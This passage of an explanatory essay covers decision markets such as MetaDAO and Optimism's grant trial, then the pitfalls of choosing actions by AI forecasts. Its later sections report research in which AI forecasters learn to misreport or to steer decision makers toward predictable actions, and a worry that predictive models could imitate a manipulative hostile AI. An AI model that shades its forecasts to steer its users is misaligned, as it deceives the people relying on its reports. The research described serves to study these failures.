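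Strnad argues that a DAO that exists to make money should arguably make the choice that maximises its token's price, since the price can also reflect things like the value holders place on taking part. That seems reasonable from the holders' point of view. But the price leaves out the interests of people who don't hold the token, so the market could approve a fee rise on users who have no alternative.

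### When confidence is part of the value

A token's price depends partly on what people believe about the organisation, so approving a proposal can change the price just by changing those beliefs. This complicates the objection that conditional prices mix an action's effect with what the action reveals.

A commenter on the essay *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* described someone who asked Kleros, a crypto organisation that was cutting costs, to hire him at above the market rate. The job might have cost holders 1% or 2% of the token's value, but the commenter would have valued the token 5% to 10% lower if the proposal passed, because he would have expected more hiring of that kind. The essay's author replied that the rule for passing stays the same after a bad proposal passes. If the approval only reveals that the organisation was already weak, the extra discount is decision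 selection bias.

An invented example shows why both are partly right. Suppose a DAO is equally likely to be sound, with a token worth $1.00, or controlled by insiders, with a token worth $0.60. A proposal to overpay an insider costs $0.02 per token. It passes 20% of the time if the DAO is sound and 80% of the time if insiders control it. The token should then trade at $0.66 if the proposal passes and $0.92 if it fails. The proposal's cost accounts for only $0.02 of this $0.26 gap. The rest arises because passage is evidence that insiders control the DAO.

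The whole gap matters to a holder who plans to sell next week, because buyers who see the proposal pass will pay her only $0.66. The conditional price is therefore the right guide for her. For someone who will hold the token for ten years, the truth about the insiders will come out whether or not the proposal passes, so rejecting it saves her two cents. The DAO is somewhere in between. If it has to raise $1 million by selling new tokens, it must issue about 1.5 million at $0.66 but only about 1.1 million at $0.92, and the extra tokens permanently dilute existing holders.

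Approval could also cause further losses, as the commenter feared, by showing others who want to take money from the treasury that nobody resisted. So the conditional price is a better target for a DAO than for a government measuring welfare, at least when the DAO depends on its token price for funds. But a DAO that aims at confidence will also pay for displays of it, such as the bronze bull, which would raise the token's price for as long as buyers took it as a sign of wealth.

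### Trying to buy a decision

The best-known attempt to buy a decision took place at MetaDAO. Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of META from the treasury at what Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* describes as a below-market price. He put $250,000 into the markets to get the proposal passed, and it failed. The article presents this as evidence that the markets resist manipulation, but it draws on an interview with MetaDAO's pseudonymous founder, Proph3t, who has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Hawkins also didn't necessarily lose the $250,000, since he would have got back whatever he spent on pass tokens when the proposal failed. He stood to gain only the discount on $50,000 of tokens, so the attempt is weak evidence of what someone would do for a larger gain.

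*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several attacks for larger prizes. In one, a consultant asks a DAO for $1 million for work it doesn't need. The token would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passes and $1.00 if it fails. The proposal passes only if the pass price is 2% above the fail price, so he has to hold the pass price at $1.02. He overpays by $0.04 for each pass token that others sell him. If they sell him 10 million, he spends $400,000 to get $1 million. The attack stops being profitable if they sell him 25 million.

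Token holders who oppose the proposal may not sell that many pass tokens, because selling them means giving up the DAO's token if the proposal passes. Someone who thinks the payment is a small waste may still want to keep her tokens. Letting people who own no tokens bet against the proposal would help, though they would need a lot of money and would have to be willing to risk it against a proposer who may know more than they do.

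In another of the essay's examples, a consultant has promised useful work that would cost him $180,000. He asks for $300,000 and buys pass tokens to keep their price up. If few people sell, he can skip the work and lose less than $180,000 on his tokens. If many sell, he does the work, which makes the tokens worth what he paid for them. The DAO therefore gets the work only when many people sell.

A proposer can also get an overpriced grant approved without trading, by threatening the DAO. Suppose a firm that provides trading liquidity for a DAO's token asks for a $500,000 grant that is worth only $100,000 to the DAO, and threatens to leave if it doesn't get the money. The overpayment lowers the pass price to $0.99, but the threat lowers the fail price from $1.00 to $0.965. The pass price then only has to beat $0.984, so the proposal passes. Traders have priced both outcomes correctly, and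 paying probably is better than losing the firm. But a DAO that must always choose the higher-priced outcome can't refuse such threats, so it receives more of them than a DAO known to refuse would.

Timing can have a similar effect. The essay imagines a $600,000 advertising campaign that is worth $1.2 million if a large exchange joins in and $100,000 if it doesn't. The exchange has a 20% chance of joining, so the campaign would lose $280,000 on average. If traders expect to learn the exchange's answer before the market closes, they overprice pass tokens, as they did with the trick coin. Here, though, the proposer can choose to bring the proposal before the answer is known.

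The essay recommends randomised decisions against this last attack, and for most of the others it recommends a reviewer who can reject vague or threatening proposals. But the reviewer could approve his own bad proposals and block other people's, so the DAO would depend on the kind of trusted person it was built to do without. MetaDAO's key-holders already have the power to act as that reviewer.

### How large and how active the markets are

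Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, dated 15 October 2026, counts 22 DAOs whose decision markets govern $50.5 million in total. That averages about $2.3 million each, which is small for a method meant to govern countries. Galaxy has a commercial interest in the subject, since in June it opened a desk that trades prediction market contracts for institutions (Galaxy, 2026), and it says that it may hold assets it writes about. No independent count seems to exist. MetaDAO's own filing confirms that markets control its treasury and its issue of new tokens, but MetaDAO is only one of the 22.

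In early 2025, Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) counted 62 decisions across nine DAOs on MetaDAO, and the number of DAOs has more than doubled since. Trading was light, with 10,318 trades from May 2024 worth $2.26 million in total, or about $219 each and roughly $54,000 per decision. One of these DAOs, Sanctum, attracted 1,648 traders over four decisions, but Galaxy warns that many may have been hoping for free tokens.

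*where are all the decision markets* attributes the thin trading to the small number of people who know enough about any one decision. Millions have a view on who will win an election, but only employees, advisers and a few competitors can judge a start-up's choice between two products, and much of what they know is secret. According to the essay, decision markets have worked when an organisation wants to collect opinions or reassure investors that nobody can spend the money without approval. MetaDAO's service for new projects provides this reassurance by locking up the money a project raises and letting investors use the market to have it returned. Prices don't need to be very accurate for this purpose, since the market only has to catch founders who plainly mean to take the money.

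### Optimism's experiment with grants

The most informative test of letting markets make decisions used play money. Optimism develops software for a family of blockchains called the Superchain. It wanted to increase the Superchain's total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of users' deposits in its apps. In March 2025 it asked forecasters to predict how much each of 22 projects would add to TVL over 84 days if it received 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. The five projects with the highest forecasts received the grants. The Grants Council, the committee that normally awards Optimism's grants, picked five from the same list.

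Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 5,898 trades by 430 participants, after the removal of 4,122 suspected bots. Participants couldn't lose real money, but the best of them won OP tokens. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) describes a ranking that gave 75% of the weight to percentage profit, and that had to be corrected because a script had read a 790% profit as 7.9%. A prize for the largest percentage profit rewards gambling, because someone with 50 play tokens and nothing to lose does better by staking them all on a long shot than by trading on what she believes.

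The forecasts were far too high. The five winners were forecast to add about $239 million in total, but according to a delegate who commented on the results, they added about $31 million. Optimism says this was because traders faced no real losses, and suspects that projects traded to win grants for themselves and that the market's opening value of 50 million influenced traders. The top ten forecasts were all between $37 million and $59 million, which fits the last explanation. The fifth and sixth projects were almost tied, but only the fifth got a grant.

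The grants depended only on the ranking, though, and by that standard the market did somewhat better:

| | Market | Grants Council |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by both | Rocket Pool, SuperForm | Rocket Pool, SuperForm |
| Chosen by one only | Balancer & Beets, Avantis, Polynomial | Extra Finance, Gyroscope, Reservoir |
| TVL growth | about $32.5 million more | |

Almost all of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market picked the two best performers and also the worst. Its top choice, Rocket Pool, added nothing, apparently because people misunderstood which deposits would count. Optimism concludes that the market's choices were at least no worse than the council's, and three projects on each side could not support a much stronger conclusion.

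The delegate objected that the council was a poor comparison because it had received little more than names on a spreadsheet. *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* also complains that the council had to guess like a trader, without knowing how the projects would use the money. Optimism replied that it had told the council to run its usual process. The delegate suggested comparing against randomly chosen projects instead, which would have been easy and more useful.

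A more serious weakness is that Optimism ranked projects only by their forecast growth with a grant. Futarchy would have subtracted their forecast growth without one. Under Optimism's ranking, an app that would grow by $40 million with or without a grant beats an app whose growth a grant would raise from $5 million to $15 million, although only the second grant would make a difference.

Optimism's follow-up suggests that this is what happened. Its *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared the five winners with the 17 other projects, using daily figures from December 2024 to June 2025. The winners grew more, but after the analysis allowed for each project's earlier growth, the effect of the grants was still positive but no longer statistically significant. With only 22 very different projects, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, even with many days of data for each.

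Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for MetaDAO, where traders do risk real money and a fail market supplies the missing forecast. One could compare token prices after proposals that barely passed with prices after proposals that barely failed, since the two groups should otherwise be alike. With only a few dozen decisions per year spread over many small DAOs, collecting enough close decisions to learn much would take years.

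## Choosing actions by an AI predictor's conditional forecasts

A manager who wants a forecast for each of her options can now ask a trained model instead of recruiting traders. She can ask what a shop would earn in Boston and what it would earn in Arcadia, then build where the forecast is higher. This is the MAX rule with a model's output in place of the prices. There are no trades to refund and no traders whose premises in Arcadia give them a stake in her choice, and forecasting an option she will probably reject takes no more computation than forecasting the favourite.

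AI systems now forecast ordinary events well enough to make choosing actions by their forecasts tempting. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which compares human and AI forecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench, announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled humans, meaning that the two were statistically indistinguishable, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. However, Telling the Future, whose writer works with one of the competing AI companies,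 describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

The tournament forecasts weren't used to choose actions. A model with an excellent record on them can still lead its user to the wrong action when the user chooses based on its forecasts.

### Sicker patients get the stronger drug

Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 patients for the same disease, half of them severely ill. Its doctors gave a strong drug to most of the severe cases and a standard drug to most of the mild ones.

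| | Took the strong drug | Survived | Took the standard drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 400 | 280 (70%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild cases | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| All patients | 500 | 375 (75%) | 500 | 410 (82%) |

The strong drug works better in both groups. But more of the patients who took the standard drug survived, because most of them were less ill to begin with.

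The hospital then trains a model on its records, which list each patient's drug and whether the patient survived, but not how ill the patient was. The model forecasts 75% survival with the strong drug and 82% with the standard one, and both figures are accurate for the patients in the records. If the hospital gives everyone the standard drug because of these forecasts, 70% will survive. That is lower than the 78.5% who survived when its doctors chose without the model, and the 82.5% who would survive if everyone got the strong drug. Training on more records of the same kind wouldn't change the forecasts.

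This is decision selection bias again, because the doctors know more than the model, just as the board knows more than the traders. The bias is worse here in one respect. Traders in a binding market forecast outcomes under the rule that will make the decision, whereas the model learned from cases where doctors chose, and the hospital no longer lets them choose. A patient who gets the standard drug because of a forecast is no more likely to have a mild case, so the 82% is wrong for him under evidential as well as causal decision theory.

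Leaving the drug out of the question doesn't help either. A model that forecasts only what usually happens to the hospital's patients would give 78.5% whichever drug the doctor was considering. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that when actions lead to different outcomes, a forecast that ignores the proposed action has an error that no amount of training can remove.

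### When luck passes for skill

With some AI systems, the operator names the result she wants and asks which action usually goes with it, instead of asking what result an action would bring. This idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that earn reward. The total reward from one attempt at a task is called its return.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on records of past attempts to predict the next action from the earlier states and actions and the total reward still to come. The operator then specifies a high total reward, and the system takes the action the network predicts. The system doesn't estimate the value of any action, but it matched or beat the best comparable methods on Atari games and several other tasks.

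In effect, the system weights each action by how often past players took it, multiplied by how much more likely the desired return was after that action than overall. This works when the same action always has the same result. When results depend partly on chance, the system also favors actions that led to the desired return by luck.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrate this with a game that has three options, each equally common in the record. One option always pays 1 point. Another pays 1 point half the time and loses 6 points the other half, so it loses 2.5 on average. The third is a losing gamble that never pays exactly 1. In 300 recorded rounds, 100 rounds of the safe option and about 50 rounds of the first gamble ended with exactly 1 point. A system that asks for 1 point and copies those rounds gambles a third of the time and averages

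1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17

although it could have had 1 point every time. More data doesn't help, because the successful rounds never include the ones in which the same gamble lost. A model that forecasts the average result of each action would give −2.5 for the gamble and 1 for the safe option, and so would avoid the mistake.

Paster and colleagues also propose a remedy called ESPER. It sorts past attempts into groups so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help to predict what chance did next. It then labels each attempt with its group's average return and conditions on that average. They compared it with the ordinary approach and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score on each task is 1.0:

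| Task | Conditioning on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The early successes hid the problem because Atari games and simulated robots involve almost no chance. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) showed in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that conditioning on return finds the best policy if the environment is deterministic, the operator asks for the right return, and that return occurs in the record. Near-determinism isn't enough. In one of their examples, one action wins with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, but past players took the first action only with probability ε.

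With ε = 0.1, 1,000 rounds contain 100 tries of the good action, of which 90 win, and 900 tries of the bad one, of which 90 also win. A system that copies the winners therefore takes each action half the time and wins 50% of its rounds instead of 90%. The operator can't fix this by asking for a different result, since the only results are winning and losing. Even when chance plays no part, the method can need impractical amounts of data, because it learns from whole attempts and can't in general join the good opening of one to the good ending of another. In another of their examples, it would need on the order of ten billion recorded attempts for a task of 20 steps.

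In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that exactly copying past successes never does worse than past behaviour. Copying successes is also common outside games. For example, developers often fine-tune language models on the models' own correct answers. Russo also proves that the relative gain at each decision is at least the variance in success rates between actions, divided by the square of the average success rate. In the example with ε = 0.1, past players won 18% of the time and copying their successes wins 50% of the time. This is a relative gain of 178%, which equals the minimum given by the formula.

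Copying past successes gains almost nothing when the actions differ little. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and past players chose them equally often, copying the successes raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Always taking the better action is easy and would raise it to 50.5%.

Copying only attempts that scored above a high threshold can strengthen the effect, but too high a threshold can favor volatile options over the one with the best average. Russo tests this on 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1. One reliably gives about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often give close to 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold helps because the reliable option clears it far more often than the others. A threshold of 0.99 hurts because the reliable option exceeds it only about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 6% for a typical volatile option. *A Survey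 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that conditioning on a high return selects actions with a high upper tail, which are not necessarily those with the best average.

### The optimizer's curse

Forecasts contain errors even when the records are complete and nobody conditions on a lucky outcome, and the highest forecast tends to be much too high. If a shop would earn exactly $100,000 in each of ten towns, and a model's forecasts have random errors that average zero with a standard deviation of $10,000, the highest of the ten forecasts will average about $115,000. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the name for this effect, the optimizer's curse, to Smith and Winkler in 2006.

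The company in this example is disappointed but hasn't chosen badly, because the towns are equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes regret, which is zero only if the company picked the best option, from the amount by which the winner's estimate overstates its value. Regret becomes likely when some forecasts are much less certain than others.

Suppose the company has opened thousands of shops in towns like Boston and knows that they earn $120,000 on average. It has also opened one shop in each of ten other kinds of town, and that shop's revenue is the model's only data on its kind. All ten kinds actually average $100,000, but single shops vary around the average with a standard deviation of $20,000. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten shops earned more than $120,000, and the highest-earning of the ten earns about $131,000 on average. So about four times in five,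 the company will pass over Boston for a town where shops earn $20,000 less on average.

A model's forecast for a rarely tried action is unreliable because its data include few examples of that action, and those few may be unusual, as when doctors try a drug only on patients for whom everything else has failed. According to *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026), methods that estimate the value of actions from a fixed dataset often overestimate the value of actions outside it.

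Checking a choice with the same model that made it doesn't reveal the error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which no policy produces any gain, yet the model used to choose the policy predicts a clear one.

*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) measures how quickly forecasts get worse outside past experience. It uses simulators of real systems and has models predict how some quantity will respond to an event, such as a change in one of the system's inputs. Every model did well when the event repeated values from the history, but skill dropped sharply when the event went beyond them, most of all for simple regression models. Skill fell further when several inputs changed together and rose when the history contained more events. A manager considering something new faces the harder conditions, and will often change price, location and staffing at once.

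### Good results for unwanted reasons

Language models aren't trained on lists of actions and returns, but a prompt can serve the same purpose as a desired return. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat such a model as a predictor of what some data-collecting process would record, which they call the model's camera. The prompt sets a condition, and the model continues the text as it would most likely continue in a world where the camera had recorded that prompt.

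Hubinger and colleagues consider a model that predicts what a camera will show in a vault holding a diamond. The user can condition on what the camera records but not on the facts behind it. The picture is the same whether the diamond stays safe or a thief steals it and puts a screen in front of the lens, so someone who always takes the action with the best-looking forecast could choose one that leads to the theft. Hubinger and colleagues agree that choosing actions directly in this way would probably require some access to what the model represents about the world beyond the picture.

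Conditions also carry information about the past. If we learn that somebody will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that it was probably there yesterday. In another of their examples, a model has to explain why Hubinger moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knew little about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, while one that knew he grew up there might infer an earthquake. If someone asked the second model how Hubinger's life would go if he moved, its forecast would include an earthquake, much as the hospital's forecasts reflected its doctors' judgement.

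As the result described in a prompt becomes more remarkable, its likely causes become stranger. Hubinger and colleagues compare "an exceptionally strong chess game" in 1990, which brilliant humans must have played, with the same phrase in 2022, when the players were almost certainly computers. The same effect can appear in business accounts. Suppose 1% of shop managers falsify their books, and that one in 1,000 honest shops and half of the dishonest ones report more than $300,000. Among 100,000 shops, 99 honest and 500 dishonest ones report that much, so a model that describes how such a shop did it will mostly describe fraud. If the target is $100,000, which 60% of honest shops and all the dishonest ones report, fewer than 2% of the shops reporting that much are dishonest.

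Beyond fraud, they worry mainly that the model will predict text written by a hostile AI. If a user asks for a full solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe, the most likely author of such a document in the model's predicted world may be a hostile AI trying to manipulate readers. Even if the model isn't superintelligent, its rough imitation of a manipulative document may still mislead. They have no experiment that shows this happening, but their samples from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, illustrate a milder problem. Under the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there is no single solution. When they presented the title as a technical report by ARC, a research group in the field, it wrote an introduction promising a solution. The new label changed what the document claimed, but nobody could tell from the text whether it had also improved the research.

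Hubinger and colleagues recommend adding conditions that only the wanted explanation would meet, such as independent reports and genuine dates and web addresses. They would also ask the predictor for work by humans, because they think the danger lies in predicting other AI systems. Adding conditions works for the shops. If an audit catches 95% of false accounts, conditioning on a clean audit leaves 25 false shops and 99 honest ones above $300,000, so fraud falls from 83% of the cases to 20%. This helps less when the user can't think of an audit that would catch the explanation she fears. Developers train most current language models further after the prediction stage, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how well the picture of a pure predictor fits models trained on human feedback, but the problem of fraud and fiction doesn't depend much on how well it fits.

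### How well language models answer "what if" questions

Unlike the hospital's model, a language model is trained on text that includes the results of randomized trials and explanations of why doctors reserve strong drugs for the severely ill. It could therefore forecast an action's effect even where the raw records mislead, if it distinguishes what the action causes from what tends to follow it. There is little evidence that language models do this reliably.

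FRI tested AI forecasters in about 2025 and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which reports conversations with FRI's researchers. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best humans on conditional questions in 2026. They were working on a better measurement, so for now, parity with the best humans on ordinary questions doesn't establish parity on conditional ones.

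Researchers can check a language model's conditional forecasts for consistency, just as readers can check those on forecasting sites. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that results on some of these checks, including one on conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with forecasting performance. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that users usually query a language model separately for each event, so nothing ensures that the answers are consistent. But consistency checks can't detect confounding. In the hospital example, half the patients took each drug, and 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 82% equals the overall 78.5%, so the forecasts are consistent even though they favour the wrong drug.

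Scoring forecasts of an action's effect requires seeing the same world with and without the action. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) do this in *ForecastBench-Sim* with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts later events. For a question about P(Y|do(A)), the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and let the computer players continue. In two pilots, they switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury.

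All nine models in the comparison had a positive average "intervention gain" in both pilots, between 0.013 and 0.062, but a control on one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, is less encouraging. The model's Brier score (its average squared error, so lower is better) was 0.169 without any condition, 0.165 with a placebo condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the real switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't just reacting to the wording of a condition, but 0.360 is also worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. They describe the pilots as demonstrations too small to settle how well models forecast interventions, and skill at a simplified game may not carry over to real decisions.

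Published experiments offer a more realistic test, because their results measure the effects of actions. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from the economics literature, with lower accuracy on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. However, a model's training data may have included the published results. *InterveneBench* (2026), a collection of 744 policy studies, includes a warning about this problem.

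*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on 40 policy evaluations famous enough that the models had probably seen them. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points when the finding was what a layperson would expect, but by only 13.8 points when it was the opposite. The three people who checked how the cases were sorted agreed only moderately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, models are least dependable when a policy's effect is unexpected, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

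### Adjusting for the reasons behind past choices

The hospital can repair its forecasts by recording severity. The model would then forecast 70% against 50% for severe cases and 95% against 90% for mild ones, and the strong drug would win in both. To forecast the result of giving everyone the same drug, the hospital averages the two groups by their share of all patients:

Strong drug: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 95% = 82.5%

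Standard drug: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

The misleading figures of 75% and 82% came from weighting the groups by their share of the patients who took each drug.

Like separate markets for each state of the world, this works only if no common cause is missing. An AI forecaster makes it easier to cover many causes, because a model can answer the 1,024 questions that ten yes-or-no causes require with some computing. But the method needs 1,024 good forecasts, and the combinations that rarely occur have the least data behind them. FRI's researchers described a causal forecast to Astral Codex Ten in roughly these terms, as a combination of many conditional ones. At least one company already tries something like it, but nobody has studied how well it works.

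### Staying close to past practice

The usual defence against poorly supported forecasts is to penalise uncertainty. In the example with ten unfamiliar towns, the company could subtract two standard deviations from each forecast. The best of the ten would then typically score $131,000 − $40,000 = $91,000, and Boston would still rank first. Alternatively, if the company knows that average revenue varies between kinds of town with a standard deviation of only $10,000, it should move each single-shop forecast four fifths of the way back to the general average of $100,000. A town would then need one shop with revenue above $200,000 to rank above Boston.

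The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats avoiding actions that the data don't support as a basic requirement for learning from fixed records. Copying successes builds in this caution. Russo proves that it is equivalent to seeking the largest improvement within a limit on departures from past behaviour, and that this limit is tightest for rare actions. With his measure of departure capped at 1, an action that past players took 1% of the time can rise to at most 11%, and one they took once in 10,000 times can rise to about once in 100.

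His guarantee against doing worse assumes that the system has the information past choosers acted on. In the hospital example, 375 of the 785 survivors took the strong drug, so a system that copies the survivors without knowing severity gives it to 48% of patients at random. Survival falls from 78.5% to 76% because the doctors' judgement about who needs the drug no longer affects who gets it. With severity in the records, the share of severe cases that get the strong drug rises from 80% to 85%, and their survival from 66% to 67%. This approach is safe but slow, and it would never choose a drug that no doctor had tried.

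### Experiments with a model's help

An experiment keeps the doctors' reasons for choosing a drug from biasing the data, and it can test actions with no past data. If the hospital assigns the two drugs by lottery to some of its patients, severe and mild cases will be about equally common in both groups, whether or not anyone records severity. The drawback is that some patients get the worse drug.

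A predictor can reduce the number of patients the trial needs. Before the trial, the model forecasts each patient's recovery from her medical history. The hospital subtracts this forecast from her actual recovery and compares the average difference in the two groups. The lottery doesn't depend on the forecasts, so their errors are the same on average in both groups and cancel out, even if the model is badly confounded. If recovery scores have a standard deviation of 20 and subtracting the forecasts reduces it to 10, the trial needs only a quarter as many patients for the same precision.

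*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) applies this principle to language models and finds their forecasts informative in its case studies. Poor forecasts don't bias the method's estimates, and in moderate or large samples they don't reduce precision either. Researchers can lose this protection if they use the model's answers in place of measurements. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) warns that naively plugging such predictions into an effect estimate can bias it, and offers a framework that can also use unstructured records, such as a doctor's notes.

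## Training AI forecasters whose forecasts steer the choice

The hospital's model was trained on choices that doctors had made without it. Once an organisation acts on a model's forecasts and keeps training the model on the results, the forecasts determine which results the model is trained on. The training reward then serves the same purpose as the expert's payment, and, as with the expert, nobody checks the forecasts for rejected actions.

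Training a model is only partly like paying a human expert, who knows the payment formula and may plan around it. Training adjusts a model's parameters towards whatever scored better, whether or not the model represents its score. Some problems therefore affect every learner, while others depend on the training method or arise only in models that can plan.

### Errors that training never reaches

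Suppose a shop would earn $100,000 in each of nine towns and $105,000 in a tenth. A model's first forecasts have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10,000. Each year a company opens a shop in the town with the highest forecast, and the result corrects that town's forecast exactly.

The company will try every town that the model overrates enough to rank first, and so discover those mistakes. But if the forecast for the best town starts below $100,000, the company will settle on one of the others and never learn that the best town was better. The chance of this is about 31%. By then the model's record will look excellent, because every forecast that the company still tests is exact.

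This happens to a learner that always reports its best estimate. A neural network might escape it, because its forecasts for different towns share parameters, so results from one town change the forecasts for the others. But those changes aren't guaranteed to be improvements.

### Steering without a plan

Acting on a forecast can make it wrong, and conditional forecasts can avoid this problem. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives an example in which a forecast of many Covid infections leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents them. A forecast of few infections leads it to do nothing, and many people fall ill. No single forecast can be right, but a forecaster can correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it.

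The pair works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about restaurants without saying what she would order at each. A forecast that she won't enjoy her meal at one of them could lead her to order something cheap there.

A model that makes conditional forecasts can also influence which action people take, and whether it learns to do so depends largely on the training method. In supervised training, each update moves the forecast for the chosen action closer to the result and takes the choice as given, so it does not favour choices that are easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, the forecast is the model's action, and training makes a forecast more likely if a high score followed it. If understating one town's revenue led the company to choose a more predictable town and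 so earned a higher score, training will make the model more likely to understate it again.

Selecting between models can have the same effect. If a developer trains several models and keeps the one with the best average score, a model that happens to understate how well the better action would do, as the lying expert did, can beat an accurate one, even though no model planned this.

Careful training might not prevent steering by a model that can plan. A model trained entirely on historical data, where its forecasts couldn't change anything, might still end up pursuing accuracy as a goal. After deployment, it could work out that it would score better by steering people towards predictable actions. Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, who wrote *Joint Scoring Rules*, thinks deliberate pursuit of accuracy is the most likely and most dangerous source of steering.

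Hudson's evidence about training comes from a toy experiment in which small networks learned to forecast which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions. One training method could adjust a forecast according to its effect on a simulated decision maker's choice. Under this method, accuracy on the chosen actions rose further than under any other. Accuracy averaged over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. The worse the forecast for an action was, the more the network's score gained from steering the decision maker away from it, so the errors compounded. Hudson built this incentive in on purpose, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training contains such an incentive.

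### Learning from a decision market

Wang and Pfeiffer tested similar incentives in software far too simple to plan. Their task was a contextual bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several actions using some information about each, then receives the result of only that action.

A decision maker chooses between two urns and wants a red one. Two thirds of the balls in a "red" urn are red, compared with one third in a "blue" urn. He starts with a probability that each urn is red and passes these probabilities to several software agents in turn. Each agent has privately drawn one ball, and returns revised probabilities. The decision maker takes the urn with the higher final probability 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. He then scores each agent on how much it improved on the previous report, and divides the score by his chance of taking that urn (90% or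 10%). Reinforcement learning adjusts the table of 12 weights that makes up each agent.

Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents with one ball each did as well as a single agent that saw all the balls. In both cases the forecasts became almost exact, and the choices fell short of the ideal only because of the 10% lottery. The single agent needed more training as the number of balls grew, but the groups did not. This suggests that companies could train a joint forecaster without showing one another their customer data, at least when the pieces of information combine as simply as the coloured balls do.

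Wang and Pfeiffer then removed the lottery, so the decision maker always took the higher-rated urn. In most runs with a single agent, the agent still learned to report accurately, although it could have scored more. In some runs, it instead learned to report too low a rating for the other urn after drawing a red ball.

An invented example shows how an agent can gain by misreporting. Suppose the starting probabilities of being a red urn are 50% for urn 1 and 70% for urn 2, and a red ball drawn from urn 1 raises its probability to 67%. If the agent reports accurately, the decision maker chooses urn 2, and the agent scores zero because it has not changed that urn's probability. If the agent instead reports 60% for urn 2, the decision maker chooses urn 1, and the agent's expected score is about 0.057 under the logarithmic rule. The decision maker's chance of getting a red urn falls from 70% to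 67%.

Understating urn 2 would bring just as much reward after a blue ball, which lowers urn 1 to 33%, but no agent learned to do it. The agent would have to push the forecast for urn 2 below 33%, and any smaller understatement reduces accuracy without changing the choice. Training that moves in small steps therefore doesn't reach the larger understatement. A model that could look ahead would find this strategy, so the honesty of these simple learners is weak evidence about capable ones.

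With three agents and no lottery, the first agent learned to overstate both urns and collected most of the reward. The later agents corrected the overstatement, and the final forecasts and choices were about as good as with the lottery. The overstatement resembles the overpricing of the trick coin, because the first agent's report on an urn is more likely to count when later agents' draws favor that urn.

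### Where the remedies break down

Random exploration, with rewards divided by the action's probability, suits a system that makes millions of low-stakes choices, such as which advertisement to show. A supervised model may not need the division if the system sometimes takes every action and the model has the capacity to learn about each one.

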